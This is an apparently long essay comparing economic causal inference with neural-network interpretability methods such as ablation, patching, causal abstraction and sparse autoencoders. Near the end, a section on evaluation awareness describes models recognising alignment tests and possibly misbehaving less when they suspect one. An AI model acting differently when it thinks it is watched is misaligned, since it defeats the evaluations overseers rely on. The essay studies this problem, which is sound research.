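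The edits did change the behavior, which may be enough for someone who only wants to change it. But an intervention can work without acting on the original cause. For example, paying families to send their children to school can raise attendance in a district where the children stay home because they have worms.

### Which failures can be measured

A patch should affect the output only through whatever the researcher claims to have changed, a requirement similar to the exclusion restriction on instruments. In Makelov and colleagues' copying network, a patch that is supposed to change a stored value instead affects the output through a dormant pathway. This violates the requirement in much the same way as a draft lottery number that affects a man's earnings by keeping him in college rather than through military service.

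Interactions and backup heads raise a different problem. When a later head compensates for an ablation, the ablation caused that compensation, so the total effect is correct. But it is a mistake to read that effect as the ablated component's normal contribution. This is closer to the problem of local average treatment effects, where economists have a valid estimate of something narrower than what they wanted to measure.

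Because further interventions are cheap, researchers can measure much of what goes wrong:

| Problem | Further test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Both noise and denoise the component | Interactions within most large sets of components |
| Compensation | Repeat the ablation with later components held fixed | Why the network compensates |
| Unnatural activations | Compare patched with natural activations, and look for newly active units | What happens on untested prompts |
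| Dormant pathway | Remove the disconnected part, or patch the whole component | Whether real signals cancel out |
| Uninformative edit | Edit random locations as well | Where the behavior normally arises |

Measuring every head's interaction only doubles the number of patched runs. Economists seldom have this option. Angrist's check on the draft lottery, which used men born in 1953, depended on a historical accident, whereas a network researcher can create a similar comparison in an afternoon.

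## Whether interventions single out one explanation

Even an ablation with none of these faults shows only that a component affects the output, which leaves open what mechanism the network uses.

### Disabling a microprocessor's transistors

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied common neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The simulation tracks the state of all 3,510 transistors. The paper treats three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the processor's behaviors. Engineers already understand the processor, so Jonas and Kording, like LaLonde, could compare their results with a known answer.

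They disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each of the three games would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling any of the remaining few hundred stopped only one or two. Each of these transistors helps carry out a simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, which one game may need when it starts and another may not. Someone who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong because disabling it stopped only that game.

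A student of electrical engineering would instead say that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends numbers from small stores called registers to a unit that does arithmetic. Every measured effect was correct, but the full list of effects did not reveal this organization. Recording without intervening did not reveal it either. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn, though they were not directly involved in setting it.

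The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* accepts that disabling parts all over a chip would not reveal how it works. It objects that damage to a brain tends to change behavior subtly, whereas a computer either runs or crashes. It adds that neuroscientists can stimulate small groups of neurons and see which others respond, which Jonas and Kording did not try on the chip. Jonas and Kording were also wary of generalizing from processors to brains. They thought disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. They also thought a correct guess about the chip's structure would be fairly easy to test.

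As with the chip, researchers can record and change everything in a language model, but the model's outputs change by degrees, as behavior does. Researchers can also do more than disable parts. For example, Wang and colleagues built their sentences around a single task and chose what to patch in. The microprocessor study is therefore strong evidence against inferring a mechanism from a list of ablation effects, but much weaker evidence against experiments that start from a hypothesis.

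### Matching a network to an algorithm

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) imagine scientists who can record and alter brain activity without limit. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued that such scientists would still be far from explaining thought, because a good explanation describes the brain at a higher level, for example as carrying out an algorithm. Researchers who study neural networks have this kind of access to the networks, but they still need a way to tell whether a network carries out a particular algorithm.

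Geiger and colleagues propose causal abstraction. An algorithm explains a network if changing a variable in the algorithm and changing the matching part of the network always have matching results:

translation of (network after the change) = algorithm after the matching change

The Stanford AI Lab illustrates this on its blog with a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get an intermediate sum, S, and then adds the third. To test it, a researcher works out what the algorithm would do if S came from a different input:

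| Input | S | Third number | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| 1, 3, 5, with S from 4, 5, 6 | 9 | 5 | 14 |

The researcher then picks a neuron that might hold S, records its activation on 4, 5, 6, and patches that activation into a run on 1, 3, 5. If the network outputs 9 + 5 = 14, that is evidence for the hypothesis. If the network instead added the last two numbers first, swapping its intermediate sum would give 1 + 11 = 12.

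Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. Each swap is ordinary activation patching, but the hypothesis predicts the exact output in advance, while an ablation usually tests only whether performance gets worse. A network can add every set of numbers correctly and still fail this test if it computes the sums differently from the algorithm.

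### Tens of thousands of explanations for one network

A perfect score would settle the matter if only one explanation could achieve it. To find out, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched networks small enough to check almost exhaustively. (Méloux also led the dead salmon study.) Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute this, including two that use different intermediate steps:

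| A | B | A or B | Not both | Only A | Only B | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A network can work out whether exactly one of A and B is true in two ways. It can check that "A or B" and "not both" are true, or it can check whether "only A" or "only B" is true. Both methods always give the same output, so only the network's internal activations could show which one it uses.

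Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then interpreted each circuit by assigning every neuron a logical operation that fitted its activations. There were about 536 such interpretations per circuit on average, and more than 45,000 in total. They also started from two algorithms and looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate steps. They found 159 assignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm, so swapping activations had confirmed two different accounts of the same network.

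Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. Keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

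These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat, because Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in which neurons carry out the same algorithm. XOR is also an unusually easy test to pass, because it has only four combinations of inputs on which a wrong explanation could fail, whereas a claim about English sentences could fail on any of thousands. Méloux and colleagues also tested a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, but those layers were tiny too. They accept that large language models may not have this problem, but think anyone who believes this should have to show it.

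In the example with ten people, the economist could have used a random draw to find out which explanation was right. In the XOR network, more than one explanation still fit after the researchers intervened, because they tested each explanation only by changing the activations it picked out. A stricter test would also require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

### How flexible a mapping should be

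To test whether a network implements an algorithm, a researcher needs a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping can take any form, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs it. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and that different inputs always produce different activations. It also assumes that, for each possible output, every layer has some activation that can produce it, and that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers.

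For example, suppose the adding network really adds the last two numbers first. Its activations on 1, 3, 5 still differ from those on every other input, so a mapping can work like a lookup table that labels them "S = 4", even though the network never calculated 1 + 3. When the researcher changes S to 9, the table supplies an activation that makes the network output 14. The hypothesis that the network adds the first two numbers first passes every swap, but the mapping is doing that addition.

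Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They tested an algorithm that tracks the order in which names appear, using the indirect-object task that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 small. With their most flexible mappings, which were neural networks, the algorithm matched Pythia models with random weights on 100% of swaps, even though a random model cannot do the task.

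The usual remedy is to restrict the mapping. Requiring each variable to have its own neurons assumes that the network stores information neuron by neuron. Distributed alignment search allows only rotations, which assumes that the network stores each variable along straight directions in the space of activations. Such assumptions are like identifying assumptions in economics, because the conclusion depends on them and the swaps don't establish them. There is evidence that networks store some information in other ways, and there is no accepted theory of how much flexibility to allow.

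The restriction seems to help. The Pythia model with 410 million weights began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A flexible mapping fitted the model almost perfectly from the start, while the accuracy of a rotation rose roughly in line with the model's ability. But rotations sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may also have learned part of the task.

Testing a mapping on new material is another safeguard, because a mapping that has only memorized its training examples will fail on new ones. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low.

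### Features that a model does not use

Restricting the mapping to straight directions is not always enough to single out one explanation. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) made up a grammatical rule that no competent model of English would follow, in which "the man next to the counter" takes "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are". Using mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations, they found a variable in Pythia-1B that linked the subject's gender to the verb's number. Swapping its value between sentences made the model favor the verb that the false rule predicted.

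The mapping had joined two unrelated directions, one that separates masculine subjects from feminine ones and one that shifts the model between singular and plural verbs. Makelov and colleagues had shown something similar with a direction that has no effect on later computation, whereas here the model may use both directions, but for different purposes.

Sutter and colleagues also tested a plausible rule, since a made-up one is unlikely to fool anyone. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. If Llama-3.1-8B does the same, patching in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Researchers had previously failed to find such a variable with rotations, but patching succeeded with the slightly more flexible mapping.

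But when Sutter and colleagues removed the two dimensions that the mapping used, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. They acknowledge that self-repair could hide a real contribution, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model adds without using those dimensions.

They also found a difference between the genuine rule and the false one that other researchers could look for. For the genuine rule, that verbs agree with singular and plural subjects, the activations from each kind of sentence lay in the region that produces the right verb before any patch. For the false rule, the activations from all the sentences started in the region for singular verbs, and the patch pushed some of them out. Testing the whole region took many more interventions than a standard swap test, but each intervention on a network takes little compute.

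### Features depend on the tool that finds them

Sparse autoencoders let researchers look for features in a model's activations without first guessing which algorithm the model uses. If every autoencoder found the same features, these might be the natural variables for explaining a network, as elements are in chemistry.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this by training autoencoders of different sizes on one layer of GPT-2 small. They compared one with 1,536 features to one with 768. Of the larger autoencoder's features, 657 (43%) had no close match in the smaller one, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure". An earlier post by the two lead researchers, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, puts the new features at about 35% of the total and describes how they checked that the features were new. When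 they added each of the 657 to the smaller autoencoder, 628 improved its reconstruction of the model's activations. Most of the features that did have a close match made the reconstruction worse, because they duplicated information the smaller autoencoder already had.

Smaller autoencoders therefore miss some features, but a larger one may also combine features that a smaller one keeps separate. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six features, one for each color and shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger one might learn nine features, one for each combination. Training rewards autoencoders for using few features at a time, so a single "blue square" feature is better than "blue" plus "square", even though it adds no information. Leask and colleagues found such combined features in practice by training a second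 autoencoder on the features of the first. A feature for Albert Einstein split into features for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others.

Results can also depend on an autoencoder's random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 131,000 features each on Llama 3 8B, changing only these weights, and found that only 30% of the features appeared in both. The figure varies a lot with the type of autoencoder and perhaps its size, since Leask and colleagues found close matches for 94% of features between autoencoders of the same size on GPT-2 small.

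The disagreement may matter less than these figures suggest. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), the features that change with the seed have little effect individually and tend to lie in the same regions of activation space each time. Similarly, two surveyors could describe the same field accurately using different axes, one north and east and the other northeast and northwest, and neither pair would be the field's true directions.

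### What "obesity" and "truthfulness" refer to

Economists and epidemiologists also have trouble choosing variables. Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman asked what it means to say that obesity causes death. A person can reach a body mass index of 20 through exercise, surgery or illness, and these may have very different effects on survival. They argued that the outcome a person would have with an index of 20 is too vague to study until someone specifies the intervention.

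*Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objected that this would rule out many accepted causes of disease, such as high cholesterol or carrying a BRCA1 mutation. Defenders replied that an intervention must be well defined but need not be something people can do. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016), in *Authors’ Reply to: VanderWeele et al.*, answered that nobody had made clear what counts as well defined.

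*Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* quotes a more practical proposal, which is to assign people at random to several ways of losing weight. If they all improved health by a similar amount, weight itself would be the likely cause. Causal abstraction has much the same requirement. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares a neural network to an economy because both have huge numbers of small, connected variables. An economist who replaces millions of prices with a single index assumes that it matters little which prices rose. Similarly, "obesity" is a good causal variable only to the extent that it matters little how a person became obese or stopped being so.

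The claim that an attention head makes a model truthful raises these problems too. "Truthful" might mean that the model's statements are correct, that they agree with what it represents internally as true, or that it admits when it doesn't know. A head could affect only one of these. If ablating it makes a model give more wrong answers, the model might have become less honest or just lost some knowledge. As in the weight-loss test, a researcher could change the supposed truthfulness variable in several ways, such as patching, ablating and amplifying it, to see whether the effects agree.

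Researchers also have to read the model's answers. The statistician David Freedman argued in 1991 that sophisticated statistical models are no substitute for what he called shoe leather. His example was John Snow, who investigated cholera in London in 1854 by going door to door to find out which company supplied each household's water. Snow therefore knew exactly what his main variable meant. Researchers studying a language model can do the equivalent by having people read and label a sample of outputs, checking that the labels match the concept, and publishing the labeling instructions with the code so that others can dispute the definition. Another language model can label thousands of outputs, but people still need to check a sample of its labels.

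This work doesn't get much cheaper when interventions do, because people still have to read the answers and decide what "truthful" should mean.

### Explanations that only need to work

Perhaps researchers don't need a single true explanation. Méloux and colleagues set out the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control a network. Similarly, physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Wu and colleagues defended distributed alignment search partly on pragmatic grounds. Paulo and Belrose call an autoencoder's features a "pragmatically useful decomposition", and Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several sizes of autoencoder and use whichever suits the task.

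This is sensible when the competing explanations make the same predictions about everything the user wants to know. But explanations that make the same predictions about one kind of intervention may differ on another. Swapping the carry-one variable in Llama changed the answers just as the algorithm predicted, which gave researchers control. Anyone who concluded that the model relied on the variable would have wrongly predicted that removing it would ruin the model's arithmetic. So even a pragmatist has a reason to care whether a network really uses a mechanism, because that claim implies many predictions beyond the ones that suggested it.

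The pragmatic view works best when researchers state in advance which predictions an explanation must get right, including some that were not used to find it. If two explanations of a neural network predict different results from an intervention, a researcher can usually run it and reject at least one of them. This is much harder in economics, where two models that fit the same history may differ only in their predictions about a policy that no government has tried.

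## Whether results carry over to other places, prompts and models

An explanation can pass every test on one network and still fail on another network or on untested prompts. Similarly, the result of an economic trial in one place may not hold in another, and economists have repeated a few kinds of trial often enough to measure how much the results vary from place to place.

### One letter, 111 trials

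Utilities pay the company Opower to mail households a two-page letter that compares their electricity use with that of 100 neighbors in similar-sized homes and suggests ways to cut it. Leaving a random group of households off a mailing list is easy, so nearly every rollout was also a randomized trial. By February 2013, 111 such trials had covered 8.6 million households at 58 American utilities. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, used the first ten to predict the average result of the other 101.

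The conditions for predicting were good. The letter was much the same everywhere, the ten sites were spread across the country, and Allcott had data on 508,000 households at those sites, including the size of their homes and how they heated them. The letters reduced electricity use at these sites by about 1.7%. Two methods of adjusting for differences between households predicted savings of about 1.9% and 1.7% at the later sites, but the actual average was 1.26%. In a national program, errors of this size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

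The adjustment made the first prediction worse. Homes with electric heat had saved more in the early trials, and the later sites had more such homes, so the adjustment raised the forecast when it should have lowered it.

Allcott traced the decline partly to which utilities joined first. Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to join early, and their customers responded more. Many utilities also began with their heaviest users, who had the most to cut, and added other households later. For-profit utilities mostly waited for early results, and their customers saved less. On average, sites that started a year later saved 0.17 percentage points less. The utility characteristics Allcott could measure explained just under a third of this decline.

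All of these trials had a random control group, so their results were internally valid. But the utilities chose whether to take part, as the ten people in the earlier example chose whether to stay in school, and their choice was related to the size of the effect. Allcott calls this site selection bias. It weakens Angrist and Pischke's advice to respond to a narrow result by collecting more results, because the new sites may be unusual in the same way as the old ones. Averaging the sites in the order they joined was less accurate than averaging the same number of randomly chosen sites, and the gap narrowed only when the last 10 to 30 had joined.

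Results of medical trials can also fail to carry over to other hospitals. In the 1990s, two large trials found that an operation on an artery in the neck was relatively effective, and its use nearly doubled. The trials had accepted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. Death rates were significantly higher at other hospitals, where some patients might have done better with drugs.

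Trials are still worth running despite these problems. For the Opower letters, using a trial result from another site gave a more accurate estimate of a site's effect than studying that site without a random control group.

### Microcredit in seven countries

Trials in different places can also disagree by chance. Meager (2019), in *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions*, reanalyzed seven randomized trials of microcredit, which means small loans to poor households, often to start or expand a business. The trials took place in Bosnia, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Mongolia, Morocco and the Philippines. Meager used a hierarchical model, which treats each result as the sum of three parts:

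estimate at a site = average effect over all sites + real difference at this site + sampling error

The standard errors show how far apart the estimates would be from sampling error alone. The model attributes any further spread to real differences between sites. For each site, the share of variation due to sampling error is

noise share = (standard error)² / ((standard error)² + variance of the real differences)

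Suppose the average effect on profit across sites is $7, a trial at one site finds $30 with a standard error of $10, and the true effects vary between sites with a standard deviation of $10. Noise then accounts for half the variance in trial results (100/200), so the best guess for that site is halfway between $7 and $30, or $18.50.

In the actual data, sampling error made up about 60% of the variation between trials, averaged over six outcomes and several ways of measuring that share. The effects in the seven countries were therefore more alike than the separate results suggested. Access to microcredit raised household business profit by about $7 every two weeks, compared with an average of $95 in the control groups. The 95% interval ran from a loss of $3 to a gain of about $25. Households that had not previously run a business gained almost nothing in any country. Those that had run one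 gained more, but the amount varied much more from place to place.

For the next site, the model also gives a 50% chance that the effect on profit will be between $0 and $11, a 25% chance that it will be negative, and a 25% chance that it will be above $11. An ordinary regression on the combined data assumes the effect is the same everywhere, and its 95% interval is about a third as wide as the forecast's.

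Meager points out that the forecast applies only to places comparable to the seven, which may be a serious restriction. Allcott found that only about 2% of the 1,903 microfinance institutions in a global database had taken part in randomized trials, and these tended to be older and larger than the rest. A hierarchical model can't correct for this, because it estimates how much effects vary using only data from the places that held trials.

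### Nudges in journals and in government

Effects can also shrink because of which results get published. A nudge, such as a postcard from a city encouraging residents to repair their homes, changes how people are asked to do something without banning anything or changing financial incentives much. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares every eligible trial run by two large American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies, with trials in academic journals. The sample sizes below come from the working-paper version (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020).

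| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| People in all trials | about 505,000 | over 23 million |
| Median size of a treatment group | 484 | 10,006 |
| Average increase in the share who act | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |
| The same, relative to the control group | 33.4% | 8.0% |

DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which small samples made worse. The typical journal trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 6.3 points, which implies a standard error of about 2.25 points. An estimate therefore had to be above roughly 4.4 points to be statistically significant, compared with about 0.6 points in the typical nudge-unit trial. If a nudge raises take-up by 2 points, every significant positive result from the typical journal trial will be more than double the true effect.

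Most of the remaining gap comes from differences between the nudges. Academic researchers more often dealt with people in person, while the government teams mostly sent letters and emails. The government trials were not exact replications, so the table does not show how a particular nudge's effect changes when a government adopts it.

Selective publication can't explain the decline in Opower's results, because Allcott had the results of all 111 trials. When an effect shrinks in a repeated study, researchers therefore need to check both whether the places differed and whether the first result was due to luck.

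### Observations that share a cause

Even within one study, a large number of observations can give false confidence. In *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004) took the wages of about 540,000 American women from 1979 to 1999, chose 25 states and a starting year at random, and used difference-in-differences to estimate the effect of an imaginary law in those states. They repeated this hundreds of times. Because the laws were imaginary, a test at the 5% level should have found a significant effect about 5% of the time, but the standard calculation found one 67.5% of the time.

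The calculation treated every woman as an independent observation, although women in the same state and year are affected by the same booms and layoffs. Allowing for that reduced the false-positive rate only to 44%. The remaining false positives arose because a state's wages tend to stay unusually high or low for several years, so 21 years of data contain much less information than 21 unrelated observations. When the imaginary laws switched on and off at random from year to year, the rate fell to 5%.

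The remedies that worked kept each state's data together. For example, a researcher can average the years before the law and the years after it, leaving two numbers per state. Bertrand and colleagues surveyed 92 difference-in-differences papers from the 1990s and found 65 that potentially had this problem and only five that had tried to correct for it.

Prompts to one network share a cause too, because they all run through weights from the same training run. Suppose researchers want the average effect of ablating a certain kind of head, over all the networks that the same training procedure could produce. If they give each network a different random sample of prompts, then

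standard error = √(variance between training runs / number of runs + variance between prompts / total prompts)

Suppose the average effect has a standard deviation of 0.3 between training runs, and the effect has a standard deviation of 1 between prompts to the same network.

| Training runs | Prompts per run | Total prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.30 |
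| 9 | 100 | 900 | 0.11 |

Treating the first row's thousand prompts as independent observations would give a standard error of 0.03, a tenth of the correct figure. Using a thousand times as many prompts would hardly reduce the correct standard error, while using nine training runs would reduce it a lot, even with fewer prompts in total.

If the claim is only about the one network, 0.03 is correct as long as the prompts are a random sample of those the claim covers, which they often are not. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences, all from 15 templates. If an effect depends on how a sentence is worded, the number of templates matters more than the number of sentences.

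### Circuits on different versions of a task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested how much such details matter. They wrote 32 versions of four tasks, varying the grammar, the difficulty or the subject matter. They then located a separate circuit for each version in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaving out tasks that a model could not do reliably. To see whether a circuit worked on another version of its task, they measured its faithfulness:

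faithfulness = (score of the circuit alone − score with everything ablated) / (score of the full model − score with everything ablated)

A circuit's faithfulness score is 1 if it fully reproduces the model's performance and 0 if it does no better than ablating everything. A circuit counts as carrying over to another version if it is about as faithful there as that version's own circuit, allowing for noise. The table shows the results for 136 pairs of versions.

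| Task | Both circuits carried over | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Saying which object is in a box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

One of the largest failures was on a task about boxes, in which the prompt lists several objects and the box each one is in, then asks what a certain box contains. Rai and colleagues found a circuit in Qwen using prompts about the first object on the list. Its faithfulness was 0.93 on those prompts but only 0.27 on prompts about the eighth object.

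Rai and colleagues see the seven pairs in which neither circuit carried over as the strongest evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for the same task. If only one circuit carries over, its mechanism may include the other's, or the two may partly overlap.

The total of 136 pairs overstates the amount of evidence, for much the same reason as in the wage data. The box task accounts for 101 of the pairs, and each version appears in several of them. Eight versions that differ only in the object's position can form 28 pairs, and one odd version would affect seven of those. The results are good evidence that circuits often fail to carry over on the box and indirect-object tasks, but they don't give a reliable failure rate for tasks in general. On the repeated-sequence task, circuits carried over in both directions in all nine pairs.

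Using a wider range of prompts does not necessarily solve the problem, because a search can join two mechanisms into one circuit that still scores well. This happened when Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit in Llama using equal numbers of addition and box prompts. The mixed circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. But the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit for boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. About 70% of the mixed circuit's connections belonged to only one of the two separate circuits.

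As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by which connections seem to matter for each one, then looking for a circuit in each group. This is like estimating the effect of an extra year of school separately for strong and weak students, except that a computer proposes the groups. They treat the groups as hypotheses that still need testing.

Small changes in wording can also show that a component does something simpler than it seemed to. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how Pythia models tell apart the meanings of words such as "lamb", which is food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". In the smallest model, with 14 million weights, two heads attended strongly from "lamb" to the word before it. When the researchers changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", one head still attended to "friendly", but the other mostly attended to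 "of", which showed that it had been following position more than meaning. Neither head worked consistently when the clue was a verb or came from a different part of the sentence.

Some heads in a model with 410 million weights passed all these tests. But ablating the best of them reduced performance only about a thirtieth as much as ablating the two heads in the small model did. This may be because the larger model has 16 times as many heads and some of them do overlapping work. So a model doesn't necessarily depend on a head that behaves consistently across prompts.

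### The same kind of head in other training runs

To find out what carries over between training runs, researchers need several networks that differ only in their seeds. EleutherAI's smaller Pythia models are among the few language models available with several seeds. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) used 36 of these networks, with nine seeds at each of four sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Trott looked for "1-back" heads, which attend from each token to the one just before it, by measuring the average share of each head's attention that goes to the previous token in sentences from ten English stories.

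These heads appeared at about the same time in every network, after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's 1-back attention. In larger models the heads appeared slightly earlier and became more specialized.

The location of 1-back heads was less consistent. In the 14-million-weight model, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed, and their location varied even more across model sizes. A head's number within its layer never carries over to another network, because the numbering is arbitrary. So the claim that 1-back heads form early in training might be true of many networks, but a claim about a particular head, such as "head 2 in layer 3 is a 1-back head", describes only one network.

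The agreement on timing is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the checkpoints could easily miss small differences. Most came from the first 1,000 steps, and the gap between them roughly doubled each time, so differences of a few hundred steps around the crucial point would be hard to see. Trott also measured only where the heads attend and did not ablate them, so we can't tell whether they do the same job in each network. Trott chose 1-back attention because it is about the simplest useful thing a head can do, arguing that if findings about networks generalize at all, they should do so here.

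### Subjects that recognize a test

A result that holds across prompts and seeds can still fail to predict what happens outside the laboratory. People may act differently when they know someone is studying them. Economists can sometimes avoid this by running trials that participants don't notice. Opower's customers generally did not know they were in an experiment, and only about 0.6% of those who received the company's letters opted out in the first year.

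It is becoming harder to keep a test hidden from a language model. The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, described a test of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. Such a test mostly measures how the model behaves when it suspects a test. In general,

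rate of misbehavior = share of cases with suspicion × rate with suspicion + share without × rate without

Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in 96% of test cases, the measured rate will be 1.4%. If it is suspicious in only 10% of cases in ordinary use, the rate there will be 9.1%. More tests of the same kind would only measure the 1.4% more precisely. Like Lucas's firms, the model behaves differently when its expectations change, so its behavior in the test is a poor guide to its behavior in ordinary use.

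The 96% figure does not show that suspicion changed the model's behavior. Considering a possibility is not the same as believing it, and if the model is just as suspicious in ordinary use, the test may still be a fair guide. The test results alone can't show whether it is. Comparing the 96% of cases with the other 4% wouldn't be enough either, because the situations that raised no suspicion probably differed in other ways, such as being more ordinary, which would confound suspicion with the kind of situation.

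Researchers can try to suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Economists can hide a trial from its participants, but they can't make a participant who knows about it forget. Suppression works as a test only if the suppressed representations correspond to suspicion and nothing else. If suppressing them also impairs the model's judgment, any extra misbehavior is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. Developers can also monitor a model after release, which gives the most direct evidence but too late to prevent the first harms.

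### More sites and more seeds

Allcott suggests that economists choose sites at random from all the places where a program might operate, which would deal with site selection just as random assignment deals with confounding. But getting sites to agree is hard. The evaluators of an American job training program created by a 1982 law originally hoped to choose sites at random, but of the 200 sites they approached, only 16 eventually agreed to take part.

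Using a new seed requires nobody's consent, so researchers who train ten networks with ten arbitrary seeds have a random sample of the networks that their training procedure could produce. They can also use Meager's hierarchical model, with training runs in place of countries, and their data would be better. In the microcredit trials, more than half of the variation between sites was sampling error. Network researchers can run enough prompts through each network to almost eliminate sampling error, so that nearly all the remaining variation between networks is real. Only the number of training runs then limits how well they can predict the result of the next one.

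Training runs take a lot of computing, though. At the speed Bordt and Pawelczyk reported, training a model with 1.5 billion weights from nine more random seeds would take 135 days on a machine with eight H100 chips. Trott could analyze 36 networks on a laptop because other people had already trained them.

More seeds also cover only the variation from chance during training, so they can't show whether a result holds for a network with a different design or different data. Trott notes that the models available for study are not a representative sample of possible models, since companies and research groups built them for their own purposes. Studying GPT-2 and Pythia because their weights are public is like studying the first ten Opower sites, except that nobody has yet measured how much the results change in the models most people use.

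Researchers with access to a model's weights, however, may not need to extrapolate from other models. They can repeat the ablation or patching experiment on that model, often within hours, whereas a government that doubts whether a foreign trial applies at home would need to run its own. The researchers still have to extrapolate from the prompts they test to the ones users will write.

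## Audits of research practice in both fields

Researchers sometimes report flukes because they look good, and these results then fail to hold elsewhere. The academic trials of nudges showed how much this selective reporting can inflate an average effect. Economists have since looked for signs of it in thousands of published results. Audits of research on neural networks are newer and much smaller.

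### Selective reporting in economics

To see whether the newer research designs had ended the selective reporting that Leamer criticized, Brodeur, Cook and Heyes (2020), in *Methods Matter*, collected 21,740 tests from 684 articles that 25 leading economics journals published in 2015 and 2018. For each one they calculated, ignoring minus signs,

z = estimate / standard error

By convention, a result is significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96. This cutoff is arbitrary, so if researchers report everything, about as many results should fall just above it as just below it. A surplus just above it suggests that researchers adjusted their analyses until they got a significant result, which is called p-hacking, or that insignificant results went unpublished.

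| Method | Significant results per 100 insignificant ones, for z between 1.76 and 2.16 | Number of results with z from 1.96 to 2.58, compared with the number expected |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental variables | 118 | 30% more |
| Difference-in-differences | 125 | 6.0% more |
| Regression discontinuity | 103 | Fewer |
| Randomized trials | Fewer than 100 | 6.5% more |

The expected numbers come from a curve fitted to results with z above 5, which are so clearly significant that nobody has a reason to adjust them. By this method, about 16% of the expected insignificant results were missing for instrumental variables, compared with 1.5% for randomized trials.

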